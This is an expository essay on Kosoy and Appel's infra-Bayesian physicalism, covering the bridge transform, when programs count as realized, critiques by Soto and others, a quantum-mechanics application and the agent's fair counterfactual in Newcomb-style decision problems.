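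Let θ be a member of the bridge transform, with mass m on α = {0, 1}, mass a on α = {0} and mass b on α = {1}. The map that sends both outputs to 0 leaves a mass of m + a on output 0, because χ deletes b. The hypothesis allows at most 0.5 there. The map that sends both outputs to 1 gives a similar limit on m + b. So

m + a ≤ 0.5 and m + b ≤ 0.5, which together give 2m + a + b ≤ 1.

If θ is a full probability distribution, then m + a + b = 1, so m must be 0. In every full distribution the transform contains, the world runs r, even though nothing in the world depends on r.

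Other members have m greater than 0, but each leaves at least as much mass unassigned. An agent that loses 1 if r is unrealized therefore has a worst-case expected loss of 0.5. Suppose there are ten programs and all 1,024 computational universes are equally probable. The highest probability that physics encodes nothing about the programs, in which case α is the whole of Γ, is then 1/1,024. If the agent instead had complete Knightian uncertainty about the outputs, that probability would be 1.

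If an agent is certain that r outputs 0, its hypothesis allows no mass on output 1, so α = {0, 1} fails completely and r counts as realized. An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 would therefore always conclude that the universe computes 2 + 2.

The transform needs Knightian uncertainty because its test moves mass from one output to another. A probability distribution fixes how much mass each output can have, so moving mass to an output usually exceeds that limit, whether or not the program is connected to physics. With Knightian uncertainty about the output, the limit on each output is 1, so the test can fail only because of the program's connection to physics. This is the main technical reason why physicalism builds on infra-Bayesianism. The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own program, because otherwise it couldn't use the test to learn where it is.

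### Partly realized and entangled programs

Kosoy and Appel use sets of computational universes because a list of realized programs would leave out some of what physics encodes. Suppose a program can output 0, 1 or 2, and a lamp lights up if the output is 0 and stays dark otherwise. If the lamp is dark, the manifest facts can be {1, 2}. The program isn't realized, because the set contains more than one output, so it would be left off the list. But it is partly realized, because physics encodes that the output isn't 0.

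*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses this to distinguish between knowing something about a computation and running it in full. An agent might use rules of thumb to narrow down the possible results of a detailed simulation of a person, but the simulation would be fully realized only if physics encoded its exact result.

Programs can also be entangled. Suppose two programs each output 0 or 1, and a screen shows only whether their outputs match. There are four computational universes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, one for each pair of outputs. If the screen shows a match, α can be {00, 11}. The two universes in α differ in both programs' outputs, so neither program is realized. But physics does encode that the outputs match, so anyone who learned one output could work out the other.

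If the agent's hypothesis already connects two programs, realizing one can realize the other. Suppose the agent is certain that a program q always outputs the opposite of r. Only two computational universes are then possible, and a screen that displays r's output picks out one of them. Every member of α agrees on q, so q is realized even if no machine has ever run its code. Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent can leave q out of Γ, apply the transform and work out q's part of the result afterwards. This makes calculations easier, but also means that "realized" depends on what a hypothesis assumes about mathematics.

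### Looking at the world in more detail

The transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. This follows from a property called downward closure. If a contribution is in Br(Θ), moving some of its mass from a set α to a smaller set that still contains y gives another contribution in Br(Θ). This is because a smaller α makes χ delete more mass, and Θ contains everything smaller than one of its members. In particular, α can always be shrunk to {y}, which makes every program realized.

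For this reason, the highest probability that a program is realized is always 1. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore studies the highest probability that the agent's program is *not* realized on a given history of observations. With the faulty display, this would be 0.7. The two probabilities can add up to 1.7 because they come from different members of the same set.

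Kosoy and Appel accept this asymmetry so that an agent doesn't have to reverse its conclusions when it gets a more detailed description of the world. Suppose the world appears to consist of a blank screen, but a closer look reveals a memory chip behind it that stores r's output. In the detailed description, r is certainly realized. If an agent had concluded from the blank screen that nothing runs r, it would have to take that back. The transform of the coarse description therefore must not rule out anything the detailed one might show.

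They state this as a theorem about refinement. Let t be a map that turns each detailed physical state into a coarser one, for example by ignoring the chip. One can apply the bridge transform to the detailed hypothesis and then apply t, or apply t first and then the transform. Every contribution that the first procedure gives, the second gives too. More detail can therefore narrow the agent's beliefs about which programs run, but it never adds a possibility that the coarser description excluded.

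The same holds when the agent keeps its description of physics but becomes more certain. If Θ₁ is a subset of Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is a subset of Br(Θ₂), because a contribution that passes the test against a smaller set also passes it against a larger one. For instance, an agent might first allow every combination of r's output and the digit on the screen, then adopt the more specific hypothesis that the screen displays the output. This would rule out the possibility that r is unrealized and add no new ones.

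Kosoy and Appel show that refining the description of the world doesn't change the beliefs about manifest facts if the added details depend on programs only through the coarse state. Examples of such details are a second screen that repeats whatever the first one shows, or a coin that lands at random next to it. An agent therefore can't make more programs count as realized just by adding such details. It also follows that the transform doesn't count copies, since α is the same whether r's output appears on one screen or eighty.

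The drawback of downward closure is that it leads to the 2021 theory's monotonicity principle. The conservative bridge transform of 2025 avoids this by giving up part of refinement. Which approach is preferable depends on how much one minds an agent changing its mind about what the world doesn't run. It seems reasonable for an agent to be unsure whether a chip is hidden behind a screen, but less clear that it should always take seriously the possibility that the world runs every program under consideration.

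### Applying the transform twice

If α captures everything that physics encodes about computations, applying the transform to α itself should add no information. Kosoy and Appel prove that it adds none. They discard the original physical states, treat each set α as a physical state, and apply the transform again to the resulting hypothesis about pairs (y, α). This gives the same manifest facts as before, apart from the smaller sets that downward closure always adds. Mathematicians call this property idempotence.

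In the working display example, the sets {0} and {1} replace the physical states "screen shows 0" and "screen shows 1". The sets carry the same information about r as the digits did, so the second transform gives {0} and {1} again. If it gave a smaller set, the first transform would have missed some information about r.

Idempotence matters because each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, so an agent can't compare hypotheses state by state. But manifest facts are always subsets of the same Γ, so the agent can discard the physical states after applying the transform without losing information about computations.

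### Mixing hypotheses

An agent is usually unsure which hypothesis is true, so it has to combine several, and the order in which it does this matters. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, the screen shows r's output under hypothesis Θ₁ and the opposite under Θ₂. Under either hypothesis the screen reveals the output, so r is certainly realized.

Mixing the two with equal weights is like tossing a fair coin to decide whether the screen shows r's output or its opposite, and leaving the coin out of the agent's description of the world. Whether r outputs 0 or 1, the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, so without the coin the digit gives no information about r's output. The total variation distance between the two cases is 0, so the transform of the mixture allows r to be unrealized with probability 1.

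Mixing can hide a computation in this way, but it can't reveal one. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any weight p between 0 and 1,

p Br(Θ₁) + (1 − p) Br(Θ₂) is a subset of Br(p Θ₁ + (1 − p) Θ₂).

So an agent that transforms each hypothesis and then averages the results always gets beliefs at least as precise as if it had averaged first.

The two sides are equal if the hypotheses have no physical states in common. If the agent includes the coin in its description, there are four physical states, such as "heads, screen shows 0", and each belongs to only one of the two hypotheses. Anyone who sees both the coin and the screen can work out r's output, so it is again certain that r is realized.

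This tells Kosoy and Appel how to handle the agent's prior. If hypothesis Θᵢ has prior weight ζᵢ, the agent applies the transform to each Θᵢ, drops the physical states and then takes the average:

Σᵢ ζᵢ · (Br(Θᵢ) with x dropped).

The result is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, α). The agent couldn't have mixed the hypotheses directly, because they describe physics in different vocabularies. But it could have put all their physical states into one large set, labeling each with its hypothesis. The theorem guarantees that this would give the same answer, because the labels keep the states separate.

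## Is there a fact about which computations run, and does the transform find it?

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton might alternate between states A and B for seven minutes. A rock also passes through seven slightly different physical states in that time. If we call its first, third, fifth and seventh states "A" and the others "B", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. John Searle similarly claimed that, under some description, the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor. If they are right, the universe trivially runs every program, so there is no smaller set of running programs for the bridge transform to find.

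David Chalmers replied that running a program also depends on what the object would have done in other circumstances. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 would have shown 6 if someone had entered 2 and 4. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers found that this condition was too weak for simple automata, because a rock with a clock and a dial can satisfy it, so he also required the object to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation.

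Chalmers considers what the object would do next if the physical situation were different, whereas the bridge transform considers what the physical world would look like if the program's output were different. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the rock goes through the same seven states whether a program r outputs 0 or 1. Changing r's output then always gives a combination that the hypothesis allows, so r can be unrealized with probability 1. Putnam's labels don't change this, because they don't link the rock's states to r's output.

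The drawback is that the agent needs a hypothesis about what the world would be like if a program returned something other than its actual output. For the program that computes 7 × 9, the agent might need a hypothesis about a world in which the answer is 16, and the laws of physics alone don't supply one. The definition also doesn't exclude contrived hypotheses. For example, r is realized in the rock under the hypothesis that the rock is warm at noon if r outputs 1 and cold if it outputs 0.

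A prior that favours simple hypotheses should give this one little weight, because it has to specify r's code but predicts little. That answer seems sensible, but so far it has moved much of Putnam's problem from the transform to the prior, which Kosoy and Appel didn't define in 2021.

### Running a program and having information about its output

Soto (2022) objects in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that the transform doesn't really find the programs that the world runs. (PreDCA is an alignment proposal that Kosoy built on the theory.) He considers two programs. One tries to prove a formal system consistent by finding a model of it, and the other tries to prove it inconsistent by deriving a contradiction. Suppose we know that exactly one will succeed within a time limit, and that a computer runs only the first.

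An agent that knows some logic knows that the two outputs are opposites. The second program therefore counts as realized although nothing executes it, as in the earlier case of a program q whose output is always the opposite of r's. Soto concludes that the transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about. He doubts that an ad hoc repair would work, because this behaviour seems to him a natural part of the framework and changing it would go against its simplicity. He thinks a repair would take a theoretical breakthrough, which he considers unlikely.

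Kosoy accepts this consequence in the comments. If she knows that a program Q is functionally equivalent to P, and P is an uploaded human (a program that reproduces a person's mind), she counts Q as an uploaded human too. Soto then offers a harder case. P searches for a model of a theory. Q simulates a room with a person and a computer that gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the same theory, and Q outputs whether the person screamed. If one of the two searches must succeed in time, anyone who knows P's output also knows Q's. Soto asks whether running P then creates a person who may be in pain.

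Kosoy answered that it doesn't. If the room existed, or if a computer simulated it in full, the universe would also contain information about everything the person did. Running P gives only one bit, whether there was a scream. That isn't enough for the transform to count the person's own program as realized, and Soto accepted this.

The reply works because a person corresponds to a very large number of outputs. It also brings back something like Chalmers's demand for internal structure, since each intermediate step of a computation can itself be a program. But it still doesn't distinguish running a program from having information about it. Something that encoded all of a person's outputs without executing the person's program would still realize that person.

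*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* endorses this view, on which something exists if the right computation is instantiated "anywhere in the universe in any way". This will not persuade readers who think that a mind has to be a process. One such reader wrote that "drinking the wine is not reading the label" in response to Kosoy's review of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

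Filan asked Kosoy about a related case, in which another agent has your source code and reasons about it, perhaps without running it. She said that ordinary infra-Bayesianism already handles such predictors and that physicalism probably adds little. The transform's test depends on how much the other agent works out. If it derives your exact action, it realizes your computation as fully as if it had run your code, but a rough guess realizes it only in part.

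### How many times does a computation run?

Soto also points out that the theory doesn't define how many times a universe runs a given computation. This is because extra copies don't change the manifest facts. Kosoy thinks the theory is right to leave this number undefined. In her view, two exact copies count once, unless both take part in a larger computation that depends on there being two.

It is hard to say when one run of a computation becomes two, which is a reason to be suspicious of counting copies. If a computer has wires twice as thick as another's, one could imagine slicing it lengthwise into two thinner computers that do the same thing. It is also hard to say why the slicing should matter to anyone inside a simulation running on it. A theory that doesn't count copies avoids these questions.

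The policy applies only to exact duplicates. The agent's program with a red room as input and the same program with a green room as input are different computations, so both can be realized. Suppose a world contains 99 copies of the agent in red rooms and one in a green room. The manifest facts include only that both computations are realized, so they don't provide the 99% confidence in seeing red that many people would say the agent should have. Soto thinks an AI built on the theory could clash with its users here, because people have strong ethical intuitions about numbers, even if those intuitions turn out to be wrong.

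### Would two agents agree?

Kosoy and Appel ask whether manifest facts are objective. An obvious reason for doubt is that any mathematical fact F in an agent's hypothesis counts as manifest, as in the earlier example of 2 + 2 = 4. Since the hypothesis is only what the agent believes, this suggests that an agent can change what the universe computes by learning some mathematics.

Their tentative answer is that the agent is part of the universe. Once it has learned F, its memory is a physical record of F, so F really is manifest. A second agent that knows the first to be a rational physicalist should agree. Physical states cover the whole history of the world, so it doesn't matter when the first agent learns F.

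This answer works when the first agent knows the fact, but not when it is certain of something false. Its memory then records a belief and not a mathematical fact, and a better-informed agent would not count the supposed fact as manifest. The 2021 transform limits how badly two agents can disagree when one has a more detailed or more certain version of the other's hypothesis. If the better-informed agent concludes that a program is realized, the other may be unsure, but it never concludes that the program is not realized.

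Kosoy and Appel hoped for theorems about when physicalist agents must agree, modeled on Robert Aumann's result that two people with the same prior can't knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event. Kosoy later conjectured that two agents would reach compatible beliefs if they shared a universe, could each see what the other sees, had no special location in it and started from similar priors. Neither would need a bridge rule, so their different viewpoints wouldn't lead them to different probabilities. She was unsure whether they would also need similar goals. If they did, using the theorem to show that an AI comes to share its user's goals would assume the conclusion.

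Nobody has proved such a theorem. Kosoy now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism, and in her review of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* she writes that the bridge transform gives the computational content of a physical theory "from the perspective of the agent". That description fits the mathematics, and it means that the realism in the new name depends partly on the agreement theorems.

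A critic who discussed the theory with Kosoy online called it a plausible guess because it gives consistent answers to many questions. But the critic could not see how to use it to resolve confusions they already had, such as whether logic or physics comes first, or whether people switch to a different algorithm when they drink alcohol. The second question seems a fair challenge, because the transform can test whether the world runs a specified program but doesn't determine which program a given person is.

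Kosoy replied that she instead judges a philosophical claim by whether one can build an elegant mathematical theory around it, whether that theory meets reasonable requirements, and whether it fits with other theories we have good reason to trust. She considers success at explaining our intuitions useful evidence, but thinks human psychology makes it noisy.

### Quantum mechanics as a test

Quantum mechanics is a hard case for Kosoy's last criterion. The theory describes a system by a wavefunction, and the Born rule converts the wavefunction into probabilities for the outcomes of any one measurement. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the wavefunction collapses to match the outcome whenever someone observes the system. On the many-worlds interpretation, it never collapses, and every outcome happens in some branch of the universe. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation adds particles with definite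 positions, whose motion the wavefunction guides.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the bridge transform to a toy agent with a policy and a memory tape. The agent observes a quantum environment, records the result and acts, and the whole system evolves without collapse. The article turns this into a physicalist hypothesis in three steps:

- A computational universe is a policy, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which policy it follows.
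- A physical state lists an outcome for every measurement that anyone could make on the agent and environment together, whether or not anyone makes it.
- For each policy, the Born rule fixes the probabilities for each measurement separately. The hypothesis leaves open how the outcomes of different measurements are correlated.

The last step follows quantum mechanics, which gives no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together, such as measurements of position and momentum. For example, if two such measurements each have two equally likely outcomes, the hypothesis allows the outcomes to always match, never match or be independent.

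In one of the article's examples, the agent observes a particle that is equally likely to be up or down, and then moves left or right. There are four policies. One possible measurement on the particle and the agent's memory together has three outcomes, with these probabilities:

| Action after up, action after down | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
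| Left, right | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Right, left | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent always moves left, so that outcome 1 is certain. If the version of the agent that saw up or the version that saw down is unrealized, α must contain at least one policy other than "left, left". It can't contain "right, right", which never gives outcome 1. The sets that contain "left, right" have a total mass of at most 1/4, because a map that sends every policy to "left, right" moves all of that mass to a pair where the hypothesis allows only 1/4. The same limit applies to "right, left". The two limits add up to 1/2, so both versions are realized with probability at least 1/2.

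This differs from Copenhagen, where exactly one version exists, and from many-worlds, where both always do. Before writing up the proofs, Kosoy expected many-worlds to turn out false and agents to split only in unusual thought experiments. The article instead describes its result as a form of many-worlds in which sets of branches have meaningful probabilities. It also suggests that the difference from Copenhagen may disappear as the number of available actions grows, but doesn't prove this.

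The agent would still see the statistics that physicists expect. Reading the memory tape at the end is one of the possible measurements, and whatever history it shows is realized. The probability that some version of the agent sees a given event is therefore at least the event's Born probability. The article also proves that if an event is very unlikely under the Born rule, such as a long run of measurements with frequencies far from those the rule predicts, the highest probability that no version of the agent sees it is close to 1.

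Kosoy summarises this by saying that only some branches are instantiated, which is a little stronger than the theorem. The 2021 transform never rules out that a computation is realized, so the improbable branches may or may not be instantiated. This may not matter for decisions, since the 2021 agent plans for the worst case, which in that theory is one where as little as possible is realized.

The article also compares an agent's expected losses under the physicalist and Copenhagen calculations. The two can differ permanently if the first observation determines everything that follows, because the physicalist calculation gives more weight to branches where the agent does well. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, then in the long run the best achievable average loss per step is the same under both.

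In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, the best action depends on the interpretation. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. For one of the friend's policies, quantum mechanics without collapse predicts Wigner's result with certainty. A friend who believes her own observation collapsed the wavefunction would expect either of two results with equal probability. If she wants to avoid a particular result for Wigner, her best policy depends on which calculation she uses. The physicalist calculation agrees with the one without collapse.

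One reader objected that Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, so the Copenhagen interpretation remains consistent as a tool for predicting observations. But a friend who has to act needs to predict Wigner's result, so she has to decide when the collapse happens.

The theory doesn't explain the Born rule, because the hypothesis assumes it for every measurement. Its advantage over many-worlds is that it gives an agent definite probabilities and losses to use in decisions. Unlike the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, it gives position no special status. According to the article, it should also extend to relativity, though nobody has shown this.

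Oddly, the agent can also be more likely to be realized partway through a history than on any of the ways that history could continue, as if some branches disappeared.

Kosoy calls the work a milestone and says she wasn't sure it would succeed. The work is a good test of whether the transform gives sensible answers in a quantum world, but a weaker test of whether it can find an agent there. The toy model starts with the agent already separated from its environment and assumes that the agent's policy affects physics. A fuller treatment would begin with physics alone and explain how the agent arises in it. Kosoy also notes that someone still has to check the results for the 2025 version of the theory.

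## How does the agent reason about its own choices?

A physicalist agent is uncertain about the outputs of programs, including its own source code, G. The input to G is a history, a sequence of the agent's actions and observations that may stop at any point. A history that runs to the end of the period the agent plans for is called a destiny. Kosoy and Appel treat G running on one particular history as one program in Γ. Every computational universe therefore assigns an action to every history, and so specifies a complete policy. If programs output only 0 or 1 and the agent has four actions, two programs together encode each action.

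The agent can obtain its own code by quining, a standard technique for writing a program that reproduces its own text. It then evaluates how much it would lose if G followed each policy.

### Supposing that G does something else

This question is a logical counterfactual, because supposing that G returns anything but its actual output means supposing something mathematically false. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism can already handle it. To suppose that G returns a particular output, the agent keeps only the contributions that put no mass on the other outputs, which is how it excludes any outcome. It needs no separate theory of what the world would be like if mathematics were different, because each of its hypotheses already links every possible output to physical states.

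This works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour. Suppose that moving left always loses 0.5 and moving right always loses 1, and that a Bayesian agent is 90% confident it will move left. Excluding "right" leaves a probability mass of 0.9, so left gets an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Excluding "left" leaves a mass of 0.1, so right gets an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the agent chooses right, the worse action. If the agent were certain it would move left, excluding "left" would leave no mass, and right would get an expected loss of 0. Kosoy calls this outcome "Nirvana". Dividing by the remaining mass, as in ordinary conditional probability, would fix the first case but leave the expected loss of moving right undefined in the second.

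With complete Knightian uncertainty, the set includes a full distribution for each action. The losses are 0.5 and 1, so the agent moves left.

The method still depends on the hypotheses being right about actions the agent doesn't take. An agent that always moves left gets no direct evidence about what moving right would do, so it has to rely on its prior or on experience with similar choices.

### False memories

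The simplest way to suppose that the agent follows a policy π is to require G to agree with π on every history. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive counterfactual. It follows updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that looks best before observing anything and assumes that every run of its program will follow that policy.

They reject this because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself with false memories. Suppose an agent runs a test twice and then pulls one of two levers. It considers two worlds equally likely:

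- In world 1, both tests show 1, and pulling lever 2 loses 1.
- In world 2, both tests show 2, and pulling lever 1 loses 1. Someone also runs G once on a false memory of two tests that showed 1. If G answers "lever 1", a machine does damage worth a further loss of 3.

The sensible policy is to pull the lever that the tests indicate. But under the naive counterfactual, this policy also commits the copy in world 2 to answering "lever 1". The agent does better by ignoring the tests and always pulling lever 2:

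| Policy | World 1 | World 2, naive | World 2, fair | Average, naive | Average, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the tests | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always pull lever 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

The fair counterfactual requires G to agree with π only on histories that meet two conditions. First, for every earlier step in the history, the world must run G on the history up to that step, and G must return the action the history records. Second, any results the agent remembers getting from its computer must be correct in the computational universe under consideration.

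In world 2, nobody runs G on the history in which only the first test has been done and showed 1. The false memory of two such tests therefore has a gap, and the fair counterfactual leaves open G's answer to that memory. The agent assumes the worst about that answer under either policy, so the damage no longer affects its choice, and the agent trusts the tests.

If its hypotheses are right, the fair agent loses more on average than it would by always pulling lever 2, because the copy really does run G. Kosoy and Appel accept this because an agent has to trust its memory to learn. Someone could plant a false memory of any experiment, so a naive agent could always have a reason to disregard what it remembers.

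The protection fails if someone runs G on every step of the false history, starting with the first test. The history then has no gap, so the agent is responsible for that copy as well. Under the definition, responsibility depends on whether each step was run, regardless of who ran it or why.

Filan asked Kosoy whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the continuity that the first condition requires. She said that neither would if the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped, because the continuity is logical, not physical. The continuity does break if the agent remembers doing something that G wouldn't do, even if the rest of the memory is accurate.

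The second condition is there because the agent uses a computer to run experiments on programs, and it could learn nothing from them if the computer returned wrong answers. Suppose the agent remembers the computer outputting 1 for a program r. In a computational universe where r outputs 0, the fair counterfactual doesn't constrain what G does after that memory.

Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative because they had only one result in its favour. They showed that the fair counterfactual for a policy π depends only on what π does on histories it could itself produce, so what π would do after an action it never takes makes no difference. If a history meets the first condition, G really takes each action the history records, and the shorter histories leading up to it meet the condition too. G must agree with π on those shorter histories, so π takes the same actions and could produce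 the history itself.

They hoped that theorems about learning would provide better support. Kosoy told Filan that they had not proved any bounds on the agent's losses, but she expected at least some simple ones. For example, if the agent loses almost nothing by running an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, it should lose about as little overall as if it had known from the start.

### The loss of a policy

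The agent transforms each hypothesis, drops the physical states and averages the results to get an ultracontribution B on pairs (y, α). To evaluate a policy π, it keeps only the contributions in B whose mass lies entirely on pairs that satisfy the fair counterfactual for π, then finds the highest expected loss among those contributions.

If C(π) is the set of pairs that satisfy the fair counterfactual and L is the loss function, the loss of the policy is

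Lpol(π) = max Σ θ(y, α) L(y, α), over all θ in B that put mass only on C(π).

The agent adopts the policy for which this number is lowest.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between left and right. It assigns a prior weight of 0.7 to a hypothesis in which a screen displays G's choice and 0.3 to one in which nothing in the world depends on G. Its loss is 0 if the world runs G and G chooses left, 0.4 if the world runs G and G chooses right, and 1 if the world doesn't run G.

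Under the first hypothesis, the transform establishes that the world runs G. Supposing that G chooses left therefore gives a loss of 0, and supposing that it chooses right gives 0.4. Under the second hypothesis, G may be unrealized whichever way it chooses, so the worst-case loss is 1 for both policies. The totals are

- left: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- right: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58

so the agent chooses left. The hypothesis in which it doesn't exist adds 0.3 to both totals and has no effect on the choice.

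Kosoy describes the procedure as updateless, because the agent chooses a whole policy in advance and never formally revises its prior. In practice the agent still responds to evidence, because its response to an observation matters mostly under the hypotheses that predict that observation. Those hypotheses therefore largely determine which response is best.

### The check against ordinary agent theory

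When an environment is separate from the agent, a physicalist should behave like an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent. Kosoy and Appel prove that it does when the environment is causal. An environment that gives definite probabilities is causal if a given destiny has the same probability under every policy that could produce it, so what the agent would have done in other situations makes no difference. A causal environment with Knightian uncertainty is built from a set of such environments.

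Such an environment becomes a physicalist hypothesis when each policy is treated as a computational universe and each destiny as a physical state. The hypothesis places no constraint on the policy, and the original environment determines which destinies may follow from each policy.

Suppose the agent moves left or right, sees a red or green light, and then moves again. A policy has to specify the first move and a second move for each of four histories, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies. If the agent goes left, sees red and then goes right, eight policies are consistent with this destiny, and α can be the set of those eight. All eight give G the same first move and the same move after "left, red", but they differ on the other three histories. G is therefore realized on the histories that happened, and the transform doesn't require it to be realized anywhere else.

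For a selfish agent, whose losses depend only on its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel rewrite the ordinary loss function in terms of computations. They prove that every policy then has exactly the same worst-case expected loss as in the Cartesian theory. The proof assumes that the environment's predictions of what the agent observes from its computer are correct. Given causality, this assumption means the agent can't use the computer to simulate itself in situations that never arise.

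A second theorem covers an agent whose computer also runs other programs. The losses are again the same if those programs are not entangled with the agent, so that their outputs don't limit which policies G could follow. The transform may not determine which of the other programs are realized (it could be all or none of them), but this doesn't affect a selfish agent's losses.

An agent can also leave other programs out of its analysis. Kosoy proves that this may give the agent less precise beliefs about where G runs, but never rules out anything that the full analysis allows.

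These theorems are a useful check on the fair counterfactual, since a bad definition could easily have given different losses in the ordinary case. But they assume the agent is separate from its environment, so they don't show that the definition is right in the cases where physicalism is supposed to improve on the Cartesian theory.

### Simulated copies

The two theories can disagree when something in the environment predicts the agent by simulating it. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

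*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* analyses this problem for Cartesian infra-Bayesian agents. It scales the losses so that gaining $10,000 counts as 0, breaking even as about 0.99, and losing $100 as 1. A policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.99 for a policy of refusing, so the agent should pay.

After tails, the predictor might make its prediction by running G on the history in which the coin landed heads. For a physicalist, this simulated run is as real as any other, so a selfish agent takes the copy's experiences into account. In the 2021 theory, such an agent judges an outcome by its best-off copy, and it assumes the worst about whatever would have happened to a copy after its program stops. If the predictor stops the simulation as soon as G has answered, the simulated copy has a loss of 1 and is never better off than the real one, so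 the expected losses are still 0.5 and 0.99.

The answer can change if the simulation continues. Suppose the prize is only $60, so that paying loses $20 on average. On a scale from 0 for gaining $60 to 1 for losing $100, breaking even counts as 0.375. A Cartesian agent refuses, because paying has an expected loss of 0.5. Now suppose that after heads, the predictor simulates the whole tails case, including the agent getting its prize. If the agent pays, it has a copy with a loss of 0 whichever way the coin lands. Paying therefore has an expected loss of 0, while refusing still has an expected loss of 0.375, so the selfish physicalist accepts a bet that loses money on average. An agent that averaged over its copies would also accept, because its expected loss for paying would be 0.25.

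Kosoy and Appel regard this kind of disagreement as an artefact. They think that agents with other goals could avoid it, for instance with a loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality", but they leave the details for later work. The disagreement could also be seen as a consequence of the theory's view of simulations. If a simulated experience is as real as any other, an agent that cares only about its experiences has a reason to give something up for a good one.

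### Is this functional decision theory?

Ogren and Kosoy say that physicalist agents use functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory prefers the action the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Ogren and Kosoy argue that causal decision theory would make physicalism considerably more complicated, because it would require defining time and causes, which a physicalist hypothesis doesn't need.

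The selfish agent's losing bet is a good one by that agent's own loss function, and functional decision theory doesn't determine what an agent should value, so the bet doesn't count against the claim. A better test of the claim is what the agent assumes about the effects of its choices.

Newcomb's problem is the standard case. An opaque box contains $1 million if Omega, a perfect predictor, expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box always contains $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already inside. For a physicalist agent, the prediction and the choice both depend on the same output of G. If the agent supposes that G takes only the opaque box, it must also suppose that this box is full, so it takes only that box and gets $1 million.

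Evidential decision theory also succeeds here, but it fails in the XOR blackmail problem. An agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. He demands $1,000 by letter if either the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying after receiving the letter would show that there are no termites. But a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000, since neither policy affects whether there are termites. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that the Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent refuses. The fair counterfactual gives the same answer, because it fixes how G responds to the letter.

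In the Cartesian version, the agent's hypothesis includes Omega's prediction and loses all its mass if the agent acts differently from that prediction. A critic objected that this amounts to crossing out the inconsistent cases by hand, so the theory only returns what its users put in. Kosoy replied that the real test is whether an agent can learn to do well when it plays such games repeatedly. She said that standard reinforcement learners manage Newcomb's original problem but can fail to reach the best result in some other games of this kind, while infra-Bayesian agents provably succeed in a large class of them. This seems a good answer because, although crossing out contradictions is a modelling choice, a theory of how an agent can discover that it faces a predictor does more than restate the problem.

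That class consists of the pseudocausal problems. A problem is not pseudocausal if some bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the bad policy. One example is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where Omega puts $1 million in one box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing the money. A Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent can believe that Omega expects it to take both. That box is then always empty, so nothing contradicts the belief, and the agent gets only $1,000.

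Occasional mistakes by Omega would solve the problem. If Omega wrongly fills the box 5% of the time, an agent that takes one box whenever it sees the million will sometimes contradict the supposed prediction. Each round then reduces the mass on the false belief by 5%, leaving less than 1% of it after 100 rounds.

Kosoy at first thought that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed without such mistakes. After Ogren pointed out that physicalist agents are different, Kosoy agreed that they would take one box in a straightforward repeated version of the problem. The fair counterfactual explains why. The agent sees the boxes before it has made any choices, so the history "the box is full" has no gap, and G has to follow the policy on that history even if the history never happens. Supposing that G would take one box on seeing the million therefore means supposing that the million is there.

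However, Kosoy also found problems where a physicalist agent may depart from the updateless ideal. In one, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The best policy is to take one box in either case and get the million. But suppose the agent's policy is to press A. A history that begins with B then contains an action that G doesn't take, so the fair counterfactual leaves G's later choice in that history open. In the worst case, G would take both boxes after pressing B, so the opaque box is empty whatever the agent does after pressing A. The agent may then take both boxes, since this gains it $1,000.

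In the other example, a light is always red, but the contents of the box depend on what the agent would do after seeing green and pressing a button. An updateless agent takes one box if it sees green, because this policy fills the box in the cases that really occur. Kosoy says that a physicalist agent may take both, since it would conclude from a memory of seeing green that its assumptions about the world were wrong.

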